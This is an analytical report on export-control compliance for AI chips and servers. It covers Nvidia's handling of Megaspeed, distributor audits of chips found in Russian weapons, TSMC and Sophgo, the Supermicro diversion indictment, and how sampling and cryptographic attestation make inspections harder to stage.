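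Such checks are sometimes routine, so the ones in 2024 did not prove that anyone suspected Megaspeed. Stronger signs of suspicion came in 2025. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of all its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police made an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive and no relation to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

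In the spring or summer of 2025, an Nvidia executive told Teter about a meeting that Jensen Huang and a colleague, Jay Puri, had held with a lawyer for Megaspeed. The meeting was about a Singaporean government investigation of Alice Huang. Teter then began talking to Megaspeed and BIS, because he understood that senior executives wanted him to find out what was going on.

None of this made further sales unlawful. Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed and was told no. That counts in Nvidia's favor, but a firm is free to refuse any customer. A no-sell list, a firm's own list of customers it will not supply, exists for cases where the law does not yet require a refusal.

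Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) gives Teter's account of what finally prompted the decision. In October 2025, Nvidia sent staff to check the hardware at Megaspeed's Malaysian site. Teter recalled that Megaspeed told them they could not open the crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. Teter wanted the staff to see everything. When he heard that they couldn't, he said, he decided, "Let's block them."

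Nvidia was sensible to block Megaspeed. Megaspeed's reason may have been true, but Nvidia could not confirm what was in the crates, and it did not need proof of diversion to stop selling. But the block came late, because by October 2025 Megaspeed had already received most of what it would ever buy directly. Huang testified that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time Nvidia blocked it.

### After the block

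Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, citing Bloomberg). Imports are not evidence of diversion, and the records don't show when the chips left Nvidia. They may already have been in transit, or a server maker may have sold them from stock.

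Nvidia's procedures allowed for the second possibility. Teter testified that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, but does not automatically tell server makers when it puts a company on the no-sell list. A server maker could therefore go on supplying Megaspeed in good faith. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if Nvidia knows the machines will go to a cloud company that is diverting chips. But that duty applies only if Nvidia knows about the diversion, and Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed without concluding that it was diverting chips.

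Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given US officials a figure 50,000 too low for the chips sold to Megaspeed through partners. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had found the missing hardware after checking more warehouses. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that discrepancy.

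Teter acknowledged that staff had not physically verified every chip and that he could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. According to the committee's summary, he also did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time, would have raised concerns. A company can reasonably decide that some losses are too small to act on, but its general counsel should be able to find out what that threshold is.

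In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its local affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was working with customs to find out whether either company had reexported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), anyone sending these companies an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

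A seller that only screened names would therefore have found no match for Megaspeed for about three years, including roughly two when Commerce was investigating it. A search for "Megaspeed" would also have missed MSFusion, Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, which are among the seven names. While the affiliates rule is suspended, a subsidiary that Megaspeed registered tomorrow would not be on the list, although most such buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would still be covered by the new license requirement for advanced chips.

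### Accounts that don't match

Nvidia's executives, its spokesman and the US government have given conflicting accounts of some basic facts.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia put Megaspeed on the no-sell list? | June 2025, in the joint statement from the Department of Justice and Commerce; an Nvidia spokesman also dated the ban to June | October 2025, in Teter's testimony |
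| When did Huang learn of it? | "Quite a bit later", in Huang's testimony | "Right away", in Teter's testimony |
| Who was in charge of export controls? | Teter, who had "ultimate control", in Huang's testimony | A "team and companywide effort", in Teter's testimony |
| Why did Nvidia stop selling? | Megaspeed refused full access in Malaysia, in Teter's testimony | Bad publicity about Alice Huang, as Teter reportedly told a White House official in 2026 |

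The two sources for the June date may not be independent. The press had reported the spokesman's date by November 10, 2026, a week before the government published its statement. Teter testified that Nvidia had not given the government the date, and he suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". This would explain how the government got the date, but not where Nvidia's spokesman got it.

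Teter said he was "certain" that the October block happened, but that it was the only one he was sure of, so he did not rule out an earlier one. People may also have mistaken a lull in orders for a block. According to the Cotton letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025, when Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling.

A dated entry in Nvidia's order system, giving the reason and the name of the person who made it, would probably settle when Nvidia acted. Any firm with a no-sell list should be able to produce such an entry within an hour. The date matters because October and June point to different weaknesses. If Nvidia acted in October, it kept the customer's account open for about five months after investigators had asked for all its sales records. If it acted in June, thousands of its chips reached that customer five months after a total ban.

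On the second question, Huang told the House leaders that he did not recall knowing the reason for the block, and added, "Nobody asked me." Teter said he told Huang that Nvidia should block Megaspeed, and that Huang "accepted it". One of them may be misremembering, since Megaspeed was by then a small account for a company of Nvidia's size. Teter was describing his own decision, which people tend to remember better, but he also had an interest in showing that he had informed his superior.

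Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in August 2025, according to the company. He testified that nobody knew about the relationship, so it could not have affected whether staff told him about the block. If nobody knew, nobody could have kept him out of decisions about Megaspeed. A compliance program can exclude an executive with a personal tie to a customer only if the executive discloses that tie.

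The disagreement over who was in charge is partly about words, because many people can share the work of compliance while one person answers for it. Teter acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he oversaw, and he evidently had the power to stop sales to a customer, because he used it. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that Teter described a group of about 52 people and that no one was "really in charge". Meeks was giving reporters his impression of a nine-hour interview, so his remark deserves less weight than the testimony. But when a chief executive and a general counsel each describe export controls as mainly someone else's job, an analyst who has a worrying file can't be sure who will act on it.

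### Nvidia's defense and its reforms

Nvidia maintains that it complied with the law. In his written testimony to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that a global team evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. Teter testified that he did not know of any diversion by Megaspeed "even today".

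No public evidence contradicts these statements about belief, but they don't fully answer the legal question because the EAR defines knowledge broadly. A seller could sincerely believe that a customer was honest and still face the charge that it had avoided finding out. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" about national security and Nvidia's chips. He made the remark to reporters after a hearing, and no court or agency has made such a finding.

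Huang also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and the Megaspeed case gives that claim some support. Commerce noticed the suspicious activity through its own monitoring, and Singaporean police could question Megaspeed's chief executive, while Nvidia's staff had no legal power to open a crate. Governments can also compel banks and company registries to identify owners, which a seller can't do.

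But journalists had no legal powers either, and they found the nearly empty offices and compared Megaspeed's imports with its capacity. Nvidia knew more than they did about what it was selling, and it could have required access to the sites before selling more. So the argument excuses a seller for failing to stop a skilled smuggler, but it is a weaker defense for a seller that reviewed a company with no revenue and an unclear owner and raised no questions.

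Nvidia has since changed how it organizes compliance. On November 17, 2026, its board announced that it was looking for a chief compliance officer, who would report to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. Six days later, when the board reinstated Huang, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier, Nvidia said that the officer would report to the board's corporate governance committee instead. This is an improvement because an officer who reports to directors can more safely question a sale that the chief executive wants. The board also set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee.

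Huang also testified that Nvidia has created the post of vice president of global intelligence, that its chief security officer will report directly to him, and that it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

Pressure for change began before the scandal. In June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Teter and the chair of the board's audit committee to ask about Nvidia's compliance with export law and the accuracy of its public statements on diversion.

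The new posts should make it clearer who is responsible for export controls. But they don't by themselves change what Nvidia asks a new cloud company with no revenue, or ensure that server makers find out when Nvidia blocks one of their customers.

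## Tracing goods through distributors and other intermediaries

Nvidia can at least see who its server makers sell to, but a maker of ordinary chips often can't, because it sells some of its chips to distributors, which stock parts from many makers and resell them in smaller lots. The maker checks the distributor, which is usually a large and respectable firm. But the distributor's customers may include brokers who sell to other brokers, and by the third or fourth sale the buyer may never have dealt with the maker.

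Distributors are useful to chipmakers because they let customers buy several makers' products in one place and give smaller customers credit, logistics and technical help, as Intel's chief trade officer told a Senate subcommittee (Rittener, 2024, *Written Testimony of Jeff Rittener*). A distributor also has a commercial reason to guard its customer list, since a maker that knows the customers can sell to them directly. Texas Instruments, which makes basic chips for products such as toothbrushes and air conditioners, increased direct sales from 35% of its revenue in 2019 to about 75% in 2023, according to one of its lawyers (Thompson, 2024, *Statement of Shannon Thompson*).

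Manufacturers use contract terms, sales reports and audits to control where distributors resell their goods. Texas Instruments bars its distributors from reselling chips into Russia and can end the contract immediately if they break the rules, but someone has to discover the breach first. Many manufacturers therefore also collect point-of-sale reports, in which a distributor lists the customers it sold to. An audit right lets the manufacturer check whether those reports are true.

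Suppose a distributor reports selling 50,000 chips to an appliance maker in Turkey, and the buyer's name passes screening. An auditor who pulls the bill of lading, the carrier's record of the shipment, might find that the chips went to a freight forwarder in Kazakhstan. The chipmaker AMD audits distributors in roughly this way, according to its chief compliance officer (Scurry, 2024, *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*). AMD staff inspect the distributor's site, review shipping papers by hand, and ask how the distributor trains its employees and screens its buyers.

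But even a good audit usually traces chips only one sale further. If the Turkish company actually takes delivery and then resells them, the distributor's records are accurate, but the maker still doesn't know where its chips went.

### American chips in Russian weapons

The United States restricted chip exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Ukrainian forces kept finding American chips in the wreckage of missiles and drones. In September 2023, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose products turned up repeatedly. Its staff spent a year reading thousands of pages of company and BIS documents, along with the firms' export data for Russia and ten other countries.

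*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, called the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking". It measured the firms against BIS's recommendations and other best practices, many of which the law doesn't require. So when it says a firm "failed" to do something, it usually doesn't mean the firm broke the law.

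The export data showed which countries to check for diversion. The four firms' combined exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, and their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher. These ratios are large partly because the starting amounts were tiny, and they don't show how much any single firm's exports grew because the subcommittee's staff pooled the four firms' figures. AMD replied that 18 of the 27 figures on the subcommittee's chart included none of its products.

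Exports to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period, even though many reports named them as Russia's two largest continuing sources of chips. Looking for sudden surges can therefore reveal a new route through a small country, but it will miss diversion within a large and ordinary trade.

The staff also looked at how the firms responded to trace requests. When investigators recover a chip from a weapon, they send the maker its model number and markings and ask where it went. Most of these requests came from Conflict Armament Research, an organization that documents weapons in war zones. The subcommittee compared the answers with how each firm audited its distributors:

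| Firm | Trace requests | Export-control audits of distributors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Answered in three to four months, with dates, distributors and intended users where it had them | Included in every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year |
| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 | Included in every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year |
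| Intel | Answered 31, more than two-thirds of them after six months or longer | No routine audits; some commercial audits touched on the subject |
| Texas Instruments | Received more than 100 from August 2022 and had answered none by July 18, 2024 | No routine audits, and none since the invasion |

When investigators ask a company to trace a part, speed matters because the answer can identify a distributor or customer that is still buying. Intel's answers weren't always useful. When investigators asked which distributors might have handled a part, Intel pointed them to the list of all its authorized distributors on its website.

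In July 2023, someone emailed a senior investigator at Texas Instruments about possible diversion by a customer of the company's largest distributor. The email named the families of parts and the companies they were meant for, and included photographs of boxes that the sender said were going to Russia. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, and so did the distributor. But Texas Instruments never audited the distributor's export controls.

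Blocking the customer was right, but the distributor had presumably accepted that customer, and an audit could have checked whether it had accepted others like it. Thompson testified that the company uses a risk assessment to decide when to audit a distributor's compliance. If photographs of boxes bound for Russia didn't trigger an audit, probably little else would have.

The firms also overlooked data they could have obtained. In early 2024, BIS gave each of them customs data and asked them to compare it with their sales records. All four found companies in their distribution chains that posed a risk of diversion to Russia. The KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, had based a June 2023 report on similar data. Several banks contacted the institute afterward to ask about the data, but no chip company did.

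This is stronger evidence than the missing audits. The customs data led directly to customers that the firms then stopped supplying, while nobody has shown how much a yearly audit reduces diversion. AMD later ran a special report in a commercial database and found 11 more suspect companies.

### The firms' answers and what has changed

At the September 2024 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, accused manufacturers of "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from benefiting Russia (Defense One, 2024). The firms answered that they had stopped selling to Russia and that diversion happened beyond their reach. Stout (2024), the head of trade compliance at Analog Devices, said in *Testimony of Michelle Stout* that the company had found no case in which it or its distributors diverted products, and that all the diversion it knew of appeared to have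 happened further down the supply chain.

That may well be true, but it makes the distributors' customers more important to check. Analog Devices seems to have accepted this. After the invasion, it barred its distributors from selling to brokers, resellers and freight forwarders, and it set up a team to review their sales reports. Stout said that these restrictions and a new red-flag process had led the company to refuse about 5,000 actual and potential customers, none of whom was on the Entity List at the time. The policy must also have turned away some legitimate buyers.

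Intel's answer is harder to reconcile with the subcommittee's findings. Rittener testified that all distributors undergo "regular audits" and that Intel screens the names of their customers. Intel had told the subcommittee's staff that not every distributor audit covered export controls. Both statements can be true, which is a good reason to ask what an audit examined before relying on it.

To explain why it had ignored the trace requests, Analog Devices told the subcommittee that it approached Conflict Armament Research in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the organization. A company should be careful about giving customer information to a stranger, but a call to BIS could have confirmed the organization's standing much sooner.

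Several firms promised changes. Analog Devices said it would audit all its distributors every year from fiscal 2025 and commission an independent audit of its own program. AMD said it would audit its own export controls in 2025 and was arranging to view or test recovered chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). To judge whether the firms followed through on these plans, a reviewer would still need to see the completed audits and what the firms did about the findings.

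By December 2024, the subcommittee had turned to government enforcement. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Blumenthal (2024) called BIS's enforcement inadequate and urged the agency to make full use of its powers. According to Fortune (2024), Texas Instruments repeated that any shipment of its chips to Russia was unauthorized and that it investigated evidence of diversion.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

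Sometimes the intermediary is the company that designed the product. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes chips to other companies' designs and sells them to those companies, which can then resell them.

In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B, an AI processor, and found silicon made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than five years. The silicon matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips made at seven nanometers or below that could be used for AI.

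The teardown was good evidence of where the chips ended up, but it couldn't show how they got there or what TSMC knew. TSMC's knowledge may matter legally, since the rule under which BIS penalized Seagate required a license only if the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the transaction.

Unlike a seller of cheap parts, TSMC had its customer Sophgo's design and knew how many chips it was making. Analysts put the number of chips matching the design at nearly 3 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025). If a designer orders millions of AI chips, someone should be selling or using products that contain them. The manufacturer can ask for evidence of those products, or it could buy one and open it, as TechInsights did with Huawei's.

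In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) attributes the figure to two unnamed people and notes that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. The Commerce Department had taken no official action at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. A November 2026 Reuters story about TSMC's China business mentions no charge or fine, so the investigation appears to be unresolved.

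BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule presumed that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-center chip unless BIS had approved or authorized its designer. Before November 19, 2026, TSMC could still examine the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs and clear them as outside US controls. According to Morrison Foerster, a new BIS rule narrows the ways a manufacturer can overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

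*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license. TSMC also requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries outside China. These details come from two unnamed people, and TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules.

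For a designer in Sophgo's position, the license requirement probably matters more than the extra checks. BIS would decide whether to allow the order, so TSMC would no longer have to decide whether to believe the customer. A customer that hides its Chinese parent could still avoid the requirement, which is presumably why TSMC is also looking at shareholders.

### Coastal PVA knew where its goods were going

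Coastal PVA, the small Californian brush maker that said it hadn't known it needed a license, also sold through distributors. BIS alleges in its *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) that Coastal made 18 sales, worth about $400,000, to two SMIC units through two distributors in China between May 2021 and May 2024. Coastal sometimes shipped directly to SMIC even though a distributor had handled the sale. BIS also alleges that Coastal knew every shipment was going to SMIC.

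Coastal would therefore have learned nothing new from better sales reports and distributor audits. It needed someone to look up SMIC on a free public list and find out what the listing meant. The brushes were only EAR99 goods, and a company with no formal export procedures could easily assume that no sale of them needed a license.

Texas Instruments screens more than 4 million orders a year, checks each customer and order several times, and reviews tens of thousands of possible matches by hand every quarter. This screening would almost certainly have caught an order addressed to SMIC Beijing, but its scale gave little protection against a distributor's unlisted customer reselling chips to Russia.

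In its settlement with Coastal, BIS set a $1.7 million penalty, more than four times the value of the sales, but suspended it for a year because the company had limited ability to pay. Coastal must also train its compliance staff and share the results of an internal audit with BIS, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). That remedy suits Coastal, but more training on the Entity List would do little for a firm that can't tell who its distributors sell to.

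Regulators can penalize a company for transfers its distributors make. BIS charged that a Chinese subsidiary of the German company Exyte caused or aided 13 transfers of EAR99 goods, worth about $2.85 million, to SMIC Beijing. The subsidiary's distributors made the transfers inside China. Exyte paid $1.5 million even though it had reported the conduct to BIS itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

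### Is tracing impossible for cheap parts?

Texas Instruments has a serious argument that it can't follow every chip. It makes tens of billions of chips a year, and some of the ones found in drones cost only a few cents. Chips last for decades, so Russia can use stock it bought lawfully before 2022 or chips taken from refrigerators. AMD adds that many of the chips recovered from weapons are counterfeit or carry false markings, which can make their origin impossible to trace.

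So no maker can guarantee that its chips will stay out of Russian weapons. Tracing can still be useful, because a compliance team can follow orders and shipments rather than individual chips. A KSE Institute witness told the subcommittee that Russia had imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods, such as chips, in more than 800,000 transactions during a period ending in October 2023. That averages about $11,000 per transaction, which would buy 22,000 chips at 50 cents each. A shipment of that size has an importer, a carrier and customs papers, even if the chips themselves are too small to label.

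AMD's answers to trace requests are also evidence that goods can be traced through distributors. For some recovered parts, AMD could name the distributor, the shipping date and the intended end user. Analog Devices told the subcommittee that its new team had blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023. Nobody knows how much of that would have reached Russia, but the team evidently found customers it had good reason to refuse.

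The subcommittee compared chipmakers with banks, which must look for money laundering even though money is easier to exchange than chips. The comparison is useful, but it makes the subcommittee's case look stronger than it is. Each bank records its part of a transfer between accounts, while a chipmaker may have no record of a broker selling its chips for cash. Banks also have a legal duty to report suspicious activity, whereas the EAR mostly leave chipmakers to decide how hard to look for diversion.

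A reasonable standard for cheap parts is that firms quickly find and cut off suspicious buyers and routes. Smugglers will set up new companies, so firms will have to keep doing this. But these efforts can make diversion slower and more expensive, and Stout cited reports that Russia was paying much higher prices for US technology.

### AI servers are easier to follow

The mass-market defense doesn't apply to AI servers. In the hypothetical Malaysian order, 200 machines cost $60 million, or $300,000 each, and each has a serial number. If sending two engineers to check them cost $15,000, that would be $75 per machine, or 0.025% of the order. At $15,000 per order, checking Texas Instruments' 4 million orders would cost $60 billion a year.

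Sellers of AI servers also have fewer customers to trace, and the large ones are easy to notice. Nvidia undercounted the chips that Megaspeed bought through partners, but Megaspeed was a single large customer, and better records could have prevented the error.

Serial numbers can't catch every diversion, because someone can remove the chips from a server, or insiders can help an outside broker falsify the paperwork, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro. A buyer can also leave the machines in place and rent their computing power to a prohibited user over the internet. A seller can still require a reseller to name the final site before shipment, list the serial numbers going there and get permission before moving them. The seller has little reason to ship $300,000 machines to a reseller that refuses those terms.

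## Inspecting goods after delivery

Even if a reseller names the final site and lists every serial number, the seller has only paperwork. To check whether 200 servers are in Johor, for example, someone has to go there or get a signal from the machines.

Government end-use checks come in two kinds. In a pre-license check, an official confirms that the buyer exists and has a believable use for the goods before BIS approves the sale. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are on site and the declared user has them. BIS has few officers abroad for this work, and they usually need the host government's cooperation. A seller can also run its own checks by sending auditors or engineers, or by hiring an outside firm.

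Even an honest and careful inspection shows only where a server was on the day of the visit, and the buyer can move it afterward. The visit also won't reveal whether the buyer rents out remote access to the server. An inspector who only counts sealed boxes can't confirm what is in them.

A staged inspection does more damage than a refused one because the seller records a pass, and compliance staff may release the next shipment because of it. When Megaspeed kept Nvidia's staff from opening crates in Malaysia, Nvidia at least knew that it hadn't seen the hardware.

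### The Supermicro case

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Supermicro, a California maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The charges are allegations, and Liaw denies them.

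According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm identified only as Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Company-1 claimed to be the end user, but prosecutors allege that the real customers were in China, and that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents to get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval. Between late April and mid-May 2025, about $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. Company-1 became one of Supermicro's 15 largest buyers, according to the indictment as reported in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026).

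Purchases on that scale should be easy to check against a buyer's premises. $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers at the $300,000 each assumed in the Malaysian example. At 12 kilowatts each, they would need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, and an electricity company would know about a customer that size.

Supermicro's compliance team seems to have asked about capacity. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes an allegation that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space. The team also put holds on shipments and started audits as the purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds, and Chang allegedly managed access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

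Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had staged "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, at a warehouse Company-1 rented, and that the real machines were already in China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these replicas over the course of the scheme.

Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again that December, when a Commerce Department official came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them beforehand, including by putting labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to the official. Some press accounts say the official was fooled, but the Department of Justice describes only an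 attempt to pass the inspection.

If the allegations are true, an auditor could have compared every sticker with Supermicro's shipping list and found no discrepancy.

### The Megaspeed charges

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors replaced the earlier indictment with one that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant. They accuse the defendants of diverting servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant.

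Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a story written with AI tools from official and press reports, reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that the company's compliance checks ruled Megaspeed out as a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

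Supermicro's staff would then have stopped Megaspeed months before Nvidia did, whether Nvidia blocked it in June or October. If prosecutors are right about Liaw, who sat on Supermicro's board, the staff were less successful at stopping him.

The four individual cases have reached different stages:

| Defendant | Alleged part in the scheme | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Directed orders while a director and senior executive | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
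| Chang | Directed orders and arranged audits from Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Sun | Brokered orders and staged replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Shao | Financed purchases and coordinated shipments to China | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Both details are unconfirmed.

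Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The plea is strong evidence that Sun took part in a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish what Liaw did. If Sun testifies, the defense will point out that Sun stands to get a lighter sentence.

### How robust was the program?

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it "maintains a robust compliance program" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

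The allegations give that description some support. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer with no stated role in the case, told Gerut that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. But compliance staff were suspicious enough to hold shipments and order audits, which is more than many programs in the public record did. The program's weakness was that senior people on the sales side, who had the most to gain from a sale, could allegedly get the holds removed and influence who did the audit.

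An earlier review had also given Supermicro some false comfort. In 2024, after its accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned, a newly appointed director investigated the company with help from outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The director reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls or knew that products might go to a prohibited user (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*). Ernst & Young had picked out those transactions. Supermicro's disclosures about the review discussed Russia but not China, although Company-1's alleged purchases began that year.

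Those 11 transactions were not a random sample, so even if the finding was accurate for them, it was weak evidence about the rest of Supermicro's exports.

The board's current investigation is broader. Two independent directors lead it, with a different law firm and forensic consultants. The general counsel and the new chief compliance officer are separately reviewing the trade compliance program. The compliance officer reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive. Both teams will give their findings directly to the independent directors, which should help because people inside the program are poorly placed to judge whether senior colleagues could override it.

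### Why a better test beats more visits

After a failure like this, a firm may be tempted to promise more inspections. A short calculation shows why that can achieve very little.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the units in an order is missing, and the buyer has put a substitute in place of each one. An inspector picks units at random. Each pick lands on a substitute with probability *f*, and the inspector then recognizes it as a substitute with probability *s*. One check therefore exposes the diversion with probability *fs*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *fs*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about:

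1 − (1 − *fs*)^*n*

Now suppose that 20 of the 200 servers in the Johor order are gone, so *f* is 0.1, and the inspector checks 22. The quality of the test makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of recognizing one substitute (*s*) | Chance that 22 checks expose the diversion | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 68% | 45 |
| 25% | 43% | 91 |
| 5% | 10% | 460 |

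The inspector would need 22 checks with a perfect test and 460 with the worst one, which is more than twice the number of servers in the order. The same 22 checks would also be enough for an order of 8,300 servers with a tenth missing, because the required sample hardly depends on the order's size.

The formula probably overstates the weak test's chance of success, because the checks are unlikely to be independent. Replicas from one workshop look alike, so an inspector who accepts one will probably accept them all. Suppose the 5% is instead the chance that the inspector knows how to recognize this kind of replica, and that this knowledge determines whether the inspector recognizes all the replicas checked or none of them. The chance of success with 22 checks is then 5% of 90%, or 4.5%. More checks by the same inspector can't raise it above 5%, even if the buyer has replaced every server.

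The inspector should choose serial numbers at random from the seller's shipping list and ask to see those machines. If the buyer's staff choose which aisle to open, they can show the inspector genuine servers even when half the order is in China.

Sampling is much less useful against small losses. If 1% of the units are missing, 22 perfect checks have about a 20% chance of finding a problem, and a 90% chance requires about 230 checks. A seller worried about a few stolen machines needs to check nearly all of them or rely on some automatic signal.

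### Making the check harder to stage

Preparing thousands of replicas takes time, so advance notice of an inspection helps a dishonest buyer. A seller can write into the contract that its staff may visit with a day's warning, or none. Honest buyers may find this awkward, since data centers restrict entry for good reasons and may need a few hours to arrange an escort, but a few hours would help a smuggler far less than two weeks. Government officials often can't arrive unannounced in another country, so the seller may be better able than BIS to surprise its customer.

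The seller should also choose inspectors without input from anyone who earns money from the sale. In the Supermicro case, this means excluding the Taiwan office and a board member who ran business development. An outside firm that reports to independent directors is safer than an employee whose manager answers to the head of sales. The seller should pay the inspector's expenses and forbid the inspector from accepting hospitality from the buyer. Rotating inspectors makes it harder for a buyer to cultivate one and reduces the chance that one person repeatedly misses the same fake.

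These measures help little if the inspector still only looks at boxes. Inspections improve most when the inspector switches on the selected machines and reads the identity of the chips inside.

Since the H100, Nvidia has built its data-center chips so that an inspector can verify their identity. Each chip holds a unique secret key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number, which the chip digitally signs with its key. The inspector can then use a certificate from Nvidia to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compare the chip's identity with the shipping records. Because the number is new each time, replaying an earlier answer won't work.

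A replica with no working chip can't respond. The test also detects a real server stripped of its valuable chips. The inspector must connect directly to the machine, because a response that arrives over the buyer's network might come from a chip in another building or country.

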